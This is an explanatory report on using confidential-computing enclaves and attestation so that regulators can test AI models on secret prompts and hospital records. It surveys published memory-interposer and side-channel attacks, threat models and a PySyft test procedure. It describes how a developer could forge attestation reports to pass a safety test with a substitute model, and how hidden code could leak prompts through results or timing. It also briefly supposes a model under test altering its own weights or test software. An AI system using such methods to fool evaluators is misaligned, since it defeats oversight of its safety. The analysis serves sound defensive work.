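| Adds a function that copies out the records | Signatures, nonce and firmware | The measurement begins 03be |
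| Attaches an unprotected GPU and borrows a report from a protected GPU elsewhere | Everything in the GPU report, including the nonce, which the host passed on | D does not match the borrowed report |
| Forwards genuine reports but substitutes its own public key | Everything in both reports | D does not match the host's key |

A host running old firmware can't pass the firmware check by reporting a newer version. An AMD chip derives its signing key from both its built-in secret and its firmware versions, so a signature made under version 1.51 does not verify against the certificate for 1.55.

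### Old firmware and borrowed GPU reports

These checks help only if the verifier applies them strictly. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, in 2022 vulnerable machines still had a "trusted" attestation status months after researchers disclosed the flaws. Chip makers and cloud companies have a commercial reason to be lenient, because stricter requirements would cut off customers whose machines are waiting for an update.

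*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for joint CPU and GPU results. In its sample result, the overall status is "affirming", which means that the machine passed, but the Intel platform is listed as "OutOfDate" with two security advisories. The sample values may be placeholders, but a key service that checked only the overall status would release its key to such a machine. A regulator should set its own minimum version and read the results for each component. Formats for this exist, such as the one in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which has separate entries for the nonce and the measurements.

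According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's GPU reports are also not tied to a particular virtual machine. An attack called TEE.fail exploited this weakness by taking a valid report from a GPU that the attacker ran and presenting it as another GPU's.

Designers have responded by joining the two reports. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU's evidence inside the signed CPU report, much as D does above. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of cloud machines, also combines the evidence from both chips in one report. The combined report is only as reliable as the program in the virtual machine, which has to check that the GPU's report came from the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted connection. Anyone who could forge the CPU's report could also include a borrowed GPU report in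 it.

Kostal and colleagues recommend that a relying party release its secret only if every component is trustworthy and bound to the others. The field that records this binding is optional and can be "true", "false" or "unknown". An inspector should treat "unknown" or a missing field as a failure.

The format assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check, and that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. A large model split across eight GPUs depends on such sharing, so the regulator would need a separate check that covers the whole group and the links within it.

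### From a hash to readable code

If the measurement is 9c41 on both Monday and Tuesday, the software has not changed, but the hospital can't tell from the measurement what the software does. With a reproducible build, the hospital's engineers can calculate the measurement from the published source code and, if the values match, read that code to learn what the software does.

Calculating the expected hash requires every component that goes into the launch. On an AMD machine, these are the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the number of virtual processors. Asad and colleagues point to a free tool, sev-snp-measure, that computes the hash from these. The hash changes if one file has a different timestamp, a library updates itself or the compiler's output varies. The hospital then can't tell from the hash whether the difference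 is harmless or a backdoor.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that not every party has to rebuild the code. Honest rebuilders all get the same value, so one outsider who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. This is a good reason for the regulator to require publication of the loader's source code. Universities or security companies could then check it, and publication should do the developer little harm because the loader contains no secrets.

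This approach is difficult in practice. Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave whose operating system has public source code and published reference values. Outsiders still could not reproduce the operating system's builds because the build process uses private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services also verified the attestation.

AMD also lets the owner of a virtual machine sign the expected measurement in advance, and the chip then starts only a virtual machine that matches it. A relying party can then accept any software that a particular signer has approved without keeping a list of measurements, which suits a service with frequent updates. For an inspection, checking the exact measurement is safer, because the signer could approve a new version that the regulator has never read.

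The CPU's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions), the firmware of its security processor and most of the GPU's firmware are closed source. Part of NVIDIA's CUDA software, which sends work to the GPU, is also closed, although it runs inside the virtual machine. A verifier can confirm that the maker issued the version of each layer in use, but cannot match that version to source code.

Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable for the CPU's closed layers. The parties already rely on the CPU maker to sign the attestation, and every customer gets the same firmware, so a host cannot plant a special version to attack one victim. This argument is good when the threat is a dishonest host, but weaker when the threat is the maker or a state that can compel it, because a weakness in every customer's chips would also be in the hospital's.

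### What a matching measurement leaves open

Attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but that code may still be harmful. If someone hides a backdoor in the software before launch, the chip measures the backdoored version correctly and signs a valid report. Attestation doesn't catch accidental bugs either. Suppose a bug in the loader lets a specially written prompt send out part of the weights with the answer. During the theft, the measurement would still match the 9c41 that every party got when compiling the program. Somebody therefore has to read the code, and because reviewers miss bugs, a short program is better than one with many features.

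Asad and colleagues note that an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine before it requests its report could make it attest to the attacker's own public key. The reports would be genuine and D would match, but the hospital would be sending its key to the attacker.

The launch measurement also leaves out files that the machine reads from disk later and code that it downloads. Designers can cover the files on disk by including a hash of the whole disk in the measured start-up files. A Linux feature called dm-verity then checks each block of the disk against that hash.

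Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain a dangerous model during a test. If the model altered its weights or its test software, they suggest, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. AMD's launch measurement could not do this, because it is fixed when the machine starts. Intel's TDX has four additional registers that can record later events, but software has to write the entries, and something has to request a new report and act on it. Halting the machine this way would therefore require extra monitoring software, which the model might also attack.

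Ordinary attestation does not show where the machine is, either. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose tying the enclave's report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component in the server. This would show that the enclave is running on hardware in a trusted data centre. The hospital would need this evidence if the law requires its records to stay in the country, because a genuine enclave abroad would pass all the checks described so far.

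### Who should do the checking

The chip maker, the cloud provider, the inspector or an independent service can act as verifier. All of them depend on the chip makers' certificates, and each adds something else that must be trusted.

| Verifier | Whom the relying party must also trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The staff and systems of its online service | One company both certifies the chip and judges the evidence |
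| Cloud provider | The host, or a company tied to it | It gives power back to the party that the enclave should exclude |
| Inspector | Nobody new for the inspector; the inspector for everyone else | It needs skilled staff |
| Independent service | The service's operator | It is one more target for attackers and courts |

A chip maker's service seems to require the least additional trust, because everyone already relies on the chip maker, but a test on a GPU usually involves two chip makers. Intel, which runs a verification service, notes that a GPU alone is not a complete enclave and depends on the CPU to establish trust in it. In the format that Kostal and colleagues propose, NVIDIA's verifier produces the GPU results and another verifier combines them with the CPU results. The hospital would get a single answer that depends on at least two companies' systems.

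The combined answer can also become outdated. The sample result in the draft is valid for eight hours, and if a chip maker revoked a certificate in that time, the result would not change. A new check before each batch of patient records would shorten the time a revocation could go unnoticed.

An inspector that runs its own verifier can build on existing software. Intel supplies libraries for checking its reports, and VirTEE, a project outside the chip companies, supplies tools for checking AMD's. *TrustMee* (2026) describes another approach, in which the attester sends the checking program with its evidence. The verifier runs that program in a sandbox and includes the program's identity in the signed result. A small institute could then handle many kinds of chips, but the relying party would still have to decide which checking programs to accept.

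Trask and colleagues recommend that every participant verify the enclave itself rather than rely on another's check. This seems right for the medical test. The hospital's key service relies only on the hospital's own check, so a careless developer could lose its weights but could not expose the patient records. A hospital without the engineers for this could delegate the check to a public institute in its own country, under the same law. The institute's verifier would still need certificates, revocation data and reference values from the chip makers. It could store copies, but the revocation data would soon be out of date.

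### Administrators who log in after launch

An enclave can pass every check and still be open to tampering afterwards. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs SSH, a common program for remote login, without a firewall. An administrator could log in and change the code after the other parties had checked its hash. Trask and colleagues recommend an operating system with SSH, keyboard, mouse and screen disabled. The parties can confirm from the source code that these are disabled before they approve the measurement.

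This is harder under Kubernetes, where an administrator can open a command line with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine (see the previous section). The launch measurement still matches because it does not record what people do after launch. If the key to the patient records is available to the whole virtual machine, the administrator can take it.

Application-level attestation gives the key to one program inside the virtual machine. In EnclaveX, which Schambach and colleagues built, a separate attestation service holds the keys and runs in its own enclave. The relying party checks that enclave before sending it a policy that specifies which measurements to accept and which keys each application may receive.

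When the virtual machine starts, a module in its kernel collects the CPU and GPU reports and sends them to the service. If the reports pass, the service gives the module a signing key and marks the machine as attested, which prevents a second copy from running under the same identity. The module then hashes the running application and signs the hash. If the hash matches the policy, the service sends the keys only to that application.

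An administrator who opens a command line would find no keys there. But only the kernel stops the administrator from copying the application's memory, so a flaw that gave the administrator control of the kernel would probably expose the keys. Earlier systems used hardware privilege levels in AMD's chips to protect an application even from the virtual machine's own operating system, but according to Schambach and colleagues, they attested only CPU enclaves and did not cover the GPU.

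For a test that lasts a few days, the parties could avoid most of this by using a dedicated machine with no login. If the program crashed, nobody could log in to repair it, so the parties would have to restart the machine, repeat the checks and load the model again.

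## Deciding whom the enclave must keep out

Once every check has passed, the hospital's key service sends its key to a machine in someone else's building. The hospital then relies on the chips to keep out the machine's owner and anyone who can break in, bribe the staff or give the owner orders. Chip makers claim protection against only some of these people. The parties to an inspection therefore need a threat model, which lists the possible attackers and what each could do.

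| Possible attacker | What it could do in the medical test | Do the vendors claim to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | Run programs beside the test and time the shared hardware | Yes, apart from many side channels |
| Remote intruder | Take over the host's operating system | Yes, apart from many side channels and denial of service |
| Cloud administrator | Control the host's software and firmware, and stop the machine | Yes, with the same exceptions |
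| Host with physical access | Attach a device to the memory, or open the GPU package | No |
| Developer | Help the host to read the prompts and records | Yes as an outsider, no if it owns the machine |
| Inspector | Supply a test program that copies out the weights | No, the other parties have to read the program |
| Chip maker | Sign a report for a machine with no enclave | No, the design relies on its honesty |
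| A state | Order any of the others to act | Only as far as they stop the party it orders |

Vendors write their threat models with cloud customers in mind. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review Google carried out with Intel, lists the attackers that TDX should withstand, including the host's management software, operating system and firmware, and other virtual machines. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), AMD and Intel exclude side channels and sophisticated physical attacks, such as probing a chip under a microscope. The technical notes *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing* list denial of service and probing the memory inside an opened GPU package as out of scope.

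Denial of service is a risk in a test, even though a stopped machine reveals nothing, because a host working with the developer could stop a test that seemed to be going badly and blame a fault. The regulator can limit this by counting every run. Each run needs the key to the prompts, so the regulator's key service records every start, and the regulator can ask for an explanation when a run produces no result.

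No setting on the chip protects against its maker. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the maker knows either the key that signs the attestation report or the secret from which the chip derives that key. A state that can give orders to a party gains that party's abilities. If a cloud company's home state wants the patient records, the hospital has to guard against a host with physical access to the chip, even if nobody at the company wishes the hospital harm.

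### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

On current server processors, the ciphertext in the memory chips depends on a key K, the physical address a and the data p:

c = E(K, a, p).

Asad and colleagues explain that the formula includes the address to stop an attacker from copying ciphertext from one place in memory to another. But the formula has no input that changes with each write, so as long as the key stays the same, equal data at the same address always gives equal ciphertext. Cryptographers call this kind of encryption deterministic.

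Suppose the enclave writes four patients' test results, one after another, to the same address. Real ciphertext blocks are longer, but two characters are enough to show the problem.

| Patient | Result | Ciphertext from key, address and data | Ciphertext if a counter also goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Negative | 7f | 7f |
| B | Negative | 7f | 19 |
| C | Positive | c2 | d0 |
| D | Negative | 7f | 4e |

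Someone who sees only the third column learns that A, B and D have the same result and that C has a different one. If they also know A's result from elsewhere, they can work out the other three without the key. The last column reveals nothing about the results.

The same weakness can expose cryptographic keys. A program that signs a message looks up entries in a small table, and the secret key determines which entries it uses. An observer who can match ciphertexts can tell which entries the program fetched and deduce the key from them.

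Intel's older SGX for consumer processors resisted this because its encryption used a value that changed with every write. Intel has discontinued it, which Sakurai attributes partly to performance. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attribute the weaker encryption on servers to the wish to protect far more memory, up to 1 terabyte instead of 512 megabytes. The change also removed protection against replay, in which an attacker restores old memory contents.

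Software on the host can no longer easily exploit the pattern. When an Intel host tries to read a confidential virtual machine's memory, the memory controller returns a fixed value instead of the ciphertext, and AMD's newest server chips have a feature with a similar purpose. But the ciphertext still travels between the processor and the memory modules, where someone with physical access can record it.

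### The physical attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, university researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. The researchers matched ciphertexts on an Intel server with older DDR4 memory and recovered a key that signs SGX attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the equipment cost at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. The researchers then forged reports that Intel's own verification library accepted.

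Battering RAM interferes with memory access rather than only observing it. The interposer makes two addresses point to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected memory through an address that looks harmless. KU Leuven, whose researchers built the device with colleagues in Birmingham, says it cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. The university says attackers could gain access to the hardware through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace.

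TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built one for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was "UpToDate", meaning it had every available security update. With that key they could sign SGX or TDX reports for programs running without any protection.

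The team also used the borrowed GPU report mentioned in the previous section to pass NVIDIA's attestation for two applications running outside any enclave. One was a front end for a language model.

AMD's chips were also vulnerable. On a Zen 5 processor, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. These keys belonged to the program in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system. In another experiment, on Intel's SGX, the researchers took an application's secret directly from its enclave without attacking the attestation key. Better protection for attestation keys would therefore not be enough, because an attacker with an interposer can also target the program's own secrets.

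In the medical test, a host with a stolen Intel key could defeat the checks in the previous section. The hospital expects a measurement beginning 9c41. The host could forge a report containing that measurement, the hospital's nonce and the host's own public key, then sign it with the stolen key. Every comparison would succeed, and the hospital's key service would send the decryption key for the patient records to an ordinary computer.

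### The vendors' replies

Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and cited its 2021 paper to that effect. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed to an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM that manipulate memory addresses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds Xeon 6 and the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable to the list of affected processors, and leaves the company's position unchanged.

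In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

A software update would probably not help much. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated it cannot change the memory encryption engine of existing processors through microcode, and they expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

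Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address. The objection seems right about how companies sell the technology, since a customer told that even the cloud provider cannot see the data will assume that this includes the provider's technicians. The vendors' position is still defensible for an ordinary cloud customer, because a large provider guards its buildings, has thousands of customers to lose, and gains little from reading one customer's memory.

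Intel also advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's two highest security levels for model weights, which are relevant to the most valuable models, call for enclaves with protection against physical attacks. Current server enclaves do not provide this protection by themselves, so at those levels the building must also protect the servers from physical attack.

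### Attacks that need only software

Several attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, and their authors carried them out with the processor's confidential mode switched on.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered prompts from virtual machines under Intel TDX. Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer converts the text into numbers by looking up each piece in a table. The host cannot read that table in the enclave's memory, but it can temporarily block parts of the memory and learn which part the program tries to use next. It can also time its own memory accesses to find out which 64-byte lines the program has just used. Because the method of arranging the table is public, the host can recognise each piece of text from the memory accesses its lookup produces.

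The team reconstructed prompts from one such recording each, with an average similarity to the originals of 91.5 percent for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3. All three Xeon processor generations they tested leaked in this way. Encryption on the GPU does not prevent this, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything. The researchers notified Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025. AMD's reply, *TDXRay*, describes the techniques as known and out of scope for AMD's chips.

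Hornetz and colleagues addressed this problem in software by writing a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the text is. They found the loss of speed acceptable for Llama 3.2's full vocabulary. Alternatively, the regulator and the hospital could each run the tokenizer on their own premises and send the enclave the resulting numbers in encrypted form, if the developer gives them the tokenizer. Any program in the enclave that turns the answers back into text or compares them with the patient records would also need memory accesses that don't reveal the data it handles.

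In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered answers as well as prompts, again under TDX. The model they attacked ran entirely on the CPU, using software that saves time by skipping inactive neurons, the units whose output is zero for a given input. The host learned which weights the program fetched, and so which neurons were active. By watching 100 neurons, at most 0.028 percent of the model's neurons of this type, it could reconstruct the text with a BLEU score above 0.95. BLEU measures the overlap between two texts, and 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7 to 7.2 percent, so the victim might not notice.

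This attack requires a copy of the model's weights, which an ordinary cloud attacker may not have but the developer in a regulatory test does. A developer that cooperates with the host is therefore better able to carry out the attack than the usual attacker in the research literature, and the parties should assume that the developer and host might work together. The parties can prevent this particular leak by agreeing on software that performs every calculation regardless of the input.

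*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) broke AMD's SEV-SNP from the host's start-up firmware. AMD's hardware keeps a table in main memory that records the security status of each memory page, and checks it before allowing any access. The chip's security processor fills in this table when the machine starts. The attack changed the routing inside the processor so that these writes did not reach the table. The table stayed in its initial state and no longer blocked the host, which could then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. None of SEV-SNP's own mechanisms detected the attack.

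The firmware is outside the trusted computing base, so AMD's design was supposed to withstand this attacker. AMD acknowledged the flaw and planned to issue CVE-2025-54510. A regulator that rents AMD machines should ask which firmware version contains the fix and require that version or later.

Swidowski and colleagues found a comparable flaw in TDX. Intel had added live migration, which lets a cloud company move a running virtual machine to another server, and a way to run virtual machines inside a protected one. These features and related changes added 34,862 lines of code. One flaw let the host fully compromise a confidential virtual machine, and four others leaked confidential memory from Intel's module. The flaws were present in the latest production release during the review in mid-2025, so a verifier that insisted on the newest version would still have accepted a vulnerable machine.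 Intel has since fixed them, and Google found no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

Intel and AMD accept responsibility for flaws like the last two and repair them, so the risk comes from flaws that nobody has reported yet. But they expect software developers to prevent leaks through memory access patterns, which Swidowski and colleagues excluded from their review. Someone on the inspection team has to check the agreed program for these leaks, because reading the source code for backdoors will not reveal them.

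### Attacks on GPUs

The GPU attacks of 2026 were different in that researchers showed them without confidential mode.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells, to alter the tables that determine which program may use which part of the GPU's memory. A program with no special rights could then read other programs' cryptographic keys and a language model's weights, and take control of the whole computer. The experiments used an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off. *GPUThor* (2026) examines bit-flip attacks on GPUs that have error correction, so switching it on may not fully prevent them.

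Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on server GPUs like the H100, which use a different type of memory, but NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations may be vulnerable, including Hopper and Blackwell. If someone did flip bits in an H100, the confidential mode's firewall might not help, because the attacking program would already be on the GPU. Encryption would not help either, because the H100 does not encrypt its memory. *CloakLM* (2026) gives speed as another reason to leave out memory encryption, since the GPU would otherwise have to decrypt the weights on every pass through the model.

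Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. They divided the GPU into partitions for different customers. By measuring timing, a program in one partition could identify the language model in another and estimate the length of its text to within 4.6 tokens on average. The customers' programs ran in ordinary containers, which separate them less strongly than enclaves would. NVIDIA told the researchers that it considers the leak too coarse to be a security issue.

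Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, observed a model running on a different GPU in the same server. Their program timed its own reads of the main memory that both GPUs used. For models that kept part of their data in main memory, it could estimate the length of each answer and sometimes detect whether the model had refused a request. In the best case it recognised refusals with a balanced accuracy of 95.5 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. It failed completely with one model, because that model answered the problematic prompts at full length instead of refusing. In a safety test, the developer could learn a good deal about what the regulator asked from a list of refused questions.

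These experiments also ran without confidential mode. The signal disappeared when data passed through a staging buffer, and the H100 uses such a buffer to exchange data with a confidential virtual machine. The attack therefore probably would not work in that mode without changes, but it might work on newer systems that remove the buffer.

All three demonstrated GPU attacks need a hostile program on the same GPU or server. Renting the whole server for the inspection can rule that out, and the multi-GPU modes often require it anyway. Other customers are therefore the easiest attackers on the list to exclude. The host is much harder to exclude because it runs the server.

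### When the inspected company owns the machine

Large AI developers operate or control many of the machines that run their models, so it would be natural for a regulator to test a model on those machines. The weights would stay in the building, and the regulator would not have to find its own GPUs. But the developer would then be the host, with physical access to the machines and complete control of their host software. The company under inspection would therefore be the attacker that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

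Chuang and colleagues describe the same mismatch in blockchain networks. Vendors design server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, but these networks use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator. The researchers showed how an operator in one network could extract secrets and profit from advance knowledge of other people's trades without being detected.

Besides reading the prompts, a dishonest developer with a stolen attestation key could run the test outside any enclave, answer the questions with a safer model than the one it sells, and return a forged report with the expected measurement. The regulator would receive a good score and apparently valid evidence for it. A company may well decide that the legal risk is too high, especially as some of its own staff would have to take part, but the price of the equipment, under $1,000, will not deter a firm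 whose product depends on the result.

Giving the machine to another party moves the exposure to different secrets.

| Owner of the machine | Other parties' secrets within its physical reach |
|---|---|
| Developer | Test prompts and patient records |
| Regulator | Weights and patient records |
| Hospital | Weights and test prompts |
| Independent host | Weights, test prompts and patient records |

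The hospital is an attractive host because the patient records would never leave its control. It has little use for the weights and probably no staff who could extract them. The developer may still refuse, because a state with authority over the hospital might have both the skill to extract the weights and an interest in doing so. The choice of host depends on motive as well as access, since an independent host can reach the most secrets but has the least reason to want them.

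### Making the location trustworthy

Several remedies try to make up for the missing physical protection.

| Remedy | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral site | An owner with no stake in the result | That owner can reach every party's secrets |
| Guarded room | Witnesses to any physical tampering | Tampering before delivery, and attacks by the host's software |
| Approved-chip list | Rejection of keys stolen from other machines | Attacks on the listed machines |
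| Proof of location or ownership | Evidence of who holds the machine | Whether that owner is honest |
| Two vendors' hardware | A second result for comparison | A second copy of every secret |

A neutral site could be a university, a national laboratory or a cloud company with no ties to the developer. Such a site removes the direct conflict of interest, but everyone also has to trust its operator and the government with jurisdiction over it. If the hospital's records may not leave its country, the site would have to be in that country.

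A guarded room reduces the need to trust the site's staff. The guards have to watch the server from when the parties choose it until they switch it off, since the WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes. To make advance tampering harder, the parties could buy several servers through ordinary sellers and pick one at random on the day. Engineers from each side could then open the case, compare the memory modules with photographs and seal the case. The server loses its temporary memory keys when it is switched off. Someone who later extracted the attestation key could forge new reports but should not be able to recover the data from this test.

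A room with guards from every side still needs an enclave, because guards can see an interposer but not a network intruder or a hidden function in the test program. The enclave protects against much of this, and it lets a developer on another continent check the program before sending the weights. The room also lets the parties agree on the host's software and disconnect the machine from the network once everything has arrived, which would make the timing attacks much harder.

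Physical security at one site is not enough if the relying parties accept reports from any genuine Intel chip. An attacker could extract a key from a machine bought second-hand and use it to impersonate the machine in the guarded room. The relying parties can prevent this by accepting reports only from chips on an approved list. The chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to one processor's identifier, so a report signed with a key from an unlisted processor is rejected even if the attacker copied everything else. For a single test, the list could contain one processor. It should also include the GPUs, because TEE.fail succeeded with a GPU report from another computer.

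Sakurai's TEE Anchor turns such a list into certificates. An organisation signs the identifier of each machine it manages, and a verifier compares that identifier with the one in the chip maker's evidence. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. The design assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, and it does not cover mismanagement or tampering in the supply chain. If a developer signed the certificates for its own servers, they would prove only that the servers belonged to the developer, so the regulator should sign them instead, after its engineers have seen the machines.

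A key stolen before the machine went on the list would still work afterwards. Sakurai suggests resetting, when the organisation first installs the machine, any platform information an attacker could use for forgery. Intel offers such a reset for SGX.

Chip makers and cloud users have developed other ways to prove where a machine is or who owns it. AMD can give a cloud provider its own signing key, so that a report shows which provider's machine it came from, but AMD intends this for cloud companies, not for regulators or hospitals. Intel's version is a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). It is open to more kinds of owner but covers only Intel's chips.

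Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* explains that the proposal by Rezabek and colleagues in the previous section relies on a root of trust from the data centre's operator as well as the chip maker's. The proposal's Trusted Platform Module takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond, and such modules have had security flaws. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Before a machine is added, members must collect evidence, for example by visiting in person, and a majority must approve it. This is slow, but it suits parties who don't trust one another better than a certificate from one of them.

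All these methods could help the hospital show that its records stayed in the country, but they would not reveal whether the owner had opened the machine's case. If the owner is the developer, proof of ownership confirms that the party the enclave must keep out could have done so.

### Two vendors' hardware

The regulator could also run the same test on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and accept the result only if they agree. A developer that wanted to fake the result would have to defeat both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking each machine and that the two chances are independent. The attacker can forge both results with probability

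0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1 percent. But the weights, prompts and records are now on both machines, and breaking either one exposes them. The probability of that is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19,

or 19 percent, nearly twice the risk with one machine. Running on two vendors' hardware therefore strengthens the integrity of the result and weakens the secrecy of everything that went into it.

The two machines' independence is also doubtful. TEE.fail exploited the same kind of memory encryption on Intel and AMD processors, so a host with physical access to both machines could use much of the same equipment on each. Both would probably contain NVIDIA GPUs, and a flaw in them would affect both results. An advantage of using the same GPUs is that the model's answers should differ little between the machines. With different GPUs, small rounding differences could change some answers, and the regulator would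 have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

Secrecy would improve only if neither machine held readable data, which would bring back multi-party computation and its overhead. A compromise with less overhead is to divide the test. The regulator could use both machines for questions it is willing to reveal, and only the one in the guarded room for the patient records and secret prompts. Comparing answers to the shared questions would expose a crude substitution of the model, but not a host that behaved honestly on those questions and cheated on the rest, so the regulator should mix the shared questions among the secret ones. The weights would still be on both machines, and the developer would have to accept that risk.

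## Running a test that neither developer nor tester can read

Once the parties have settled on a machine, they must agree on what software it will run. In the medical test, the regulator wants to run a program that scores the model's answers, and the developer wants to run its own inference code, the software that turns a prompt into an answer. Each program will handle another party's secrets and could copy them out of the machine.

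Trask and colleagues, whose test of a Google model is discussed above, designed a procedure for this kind of test and used it in two pilots in 2026. They worry about accidental leaks as well as cheating. A prompt sent through a developer's API may be logged, and the log may end up in the next model's training data. They cite Xu and colleagues, who in 2024 found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested. If the developer never holds the prompts, it can't train on them by accident.

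### From launch to shutdown

The procedure uses PySyft, OpenMined's software for running one organisation's code on another's private data. Trask and colleagues describe it for two parties. With the hospital added, the medical test would go as follows:

1. The developer, the regulator and the hospital agree to hold the test, and each prepares its own data and code.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts PySyft in it.
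3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report and checks the measurements for itself.
4. Each party uploads a mock version of its secret material, which the others download and use to write and debug their code.
5. Each party sends its real material and its code to the enclave over an encrypted connection. Nothing runs yet.
6. Each party reads the others' code, apart from any hidden passages, and approves or rejects it.
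7. Once every party has approved, the enclave runs the test.
8. The enclave sends the result to the recipients that the parties chose when they submitted the code.
9. The enclave shuts down, and its temporary memory keys disappear.

The hospital's mock file would have the same columns as the real records but describe invented patients. If the model has a standard chat interface, the developer can name that interface instead of providing a mock model.

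The party that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other privileges. The regulator should probably rent it, so that the developer cannot end a test that is going badly, although the operator of the physical machine still could.

All parties give their approval before the run, so nobody can withhold consent after seeing a poor score. The regulator should also insist on receiving the results, because if only the developer received them, it could publish only the good ones. Trask and colleagues mention a case from Singh and colleagues' work on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where one leading company tested 27 private versions of its model and published the one with the top score.

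### Approving code that the other side wants to hide

Trask and colleagues start from the millionaires' problem, a classic puzzle in cryptography in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. An enclave can solve this by running a short program that compares two numbers. The program contains no secrets, so both millionaires can read it, check that the enclave is running it, and then send in their balances.

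Inference code contains secrets, such as the model's architecture and the methods that make it run fast. An evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. If both sides hide their code, neither can check what the other's code will do, even if the measurements match.

The proposed solution relies on the fact that the smallest operations in a program are not secret. Most inference code calls open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX to add and multiply arrays of numbers. The developer's secret is which operations the code uses and in what order. The developer can therefore redact the passages that reveal this, and a tool called syft-restrict certifies that the redacted passages use only operations on an agreed allow-list. No operation on the list can send data over a network or write it anywhere from which it could leave the enclave.

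An invented example shows how the tool would treat four redacted lines.

| What the hidden line does | Is the operation on the list? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the prompt's numbers by a set of weights | Yes | Accepted |
| Adds the result to an earlier one | Yes | Accepted |
| Opens a connection to the developer's server | No | Rejected |
| Calls the developer's own fast routine, whose source is secret | No | Rejected |

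The regulator would learn that the first two lines do arithmetic, but not which arithmetic. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the fourth line is harmless.

An allow-list blocks the obvious ways out, but hidden code can also put secrets into the result. The developer's code reads the prompts and writes the answers, so if the developer received the answers, its code could hide the prompts in them. Short results leave much less room. Suppose the developer receives only a whole-number percentage for each of 12 topics. Each percentage has 101 possible values, so together they carry at most

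12 × log₂ 101 ≈ 80 bits,

or about ten characters of text. Rules of this kind, which the enclave enforces on what information may leave it, are called egress control.

The regulator's hidden code could likewise copy weights into what looks like a table of scores. Trask and colleagues say the evaluator's allow-list should also exclude operations that leak the developer's intellectual property, but they don't say which operations those are. If a test only scores the model's answers, the parties could avoid the problem by giving the scoring program the model's text output and no access to its weights.

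Timing is harder to control. Using only permitted arithmetic, hidden code could send one bit per token to anyone timing the machine from outside, by finishing each token slightly early or slightly late. An answer of 200 tokens could then carry 25 characters of the prompt. To receive the signal, the developer would have to be the host or work with the host. Processing many prompts in one batch and adding random delays would make the signal harder to read.

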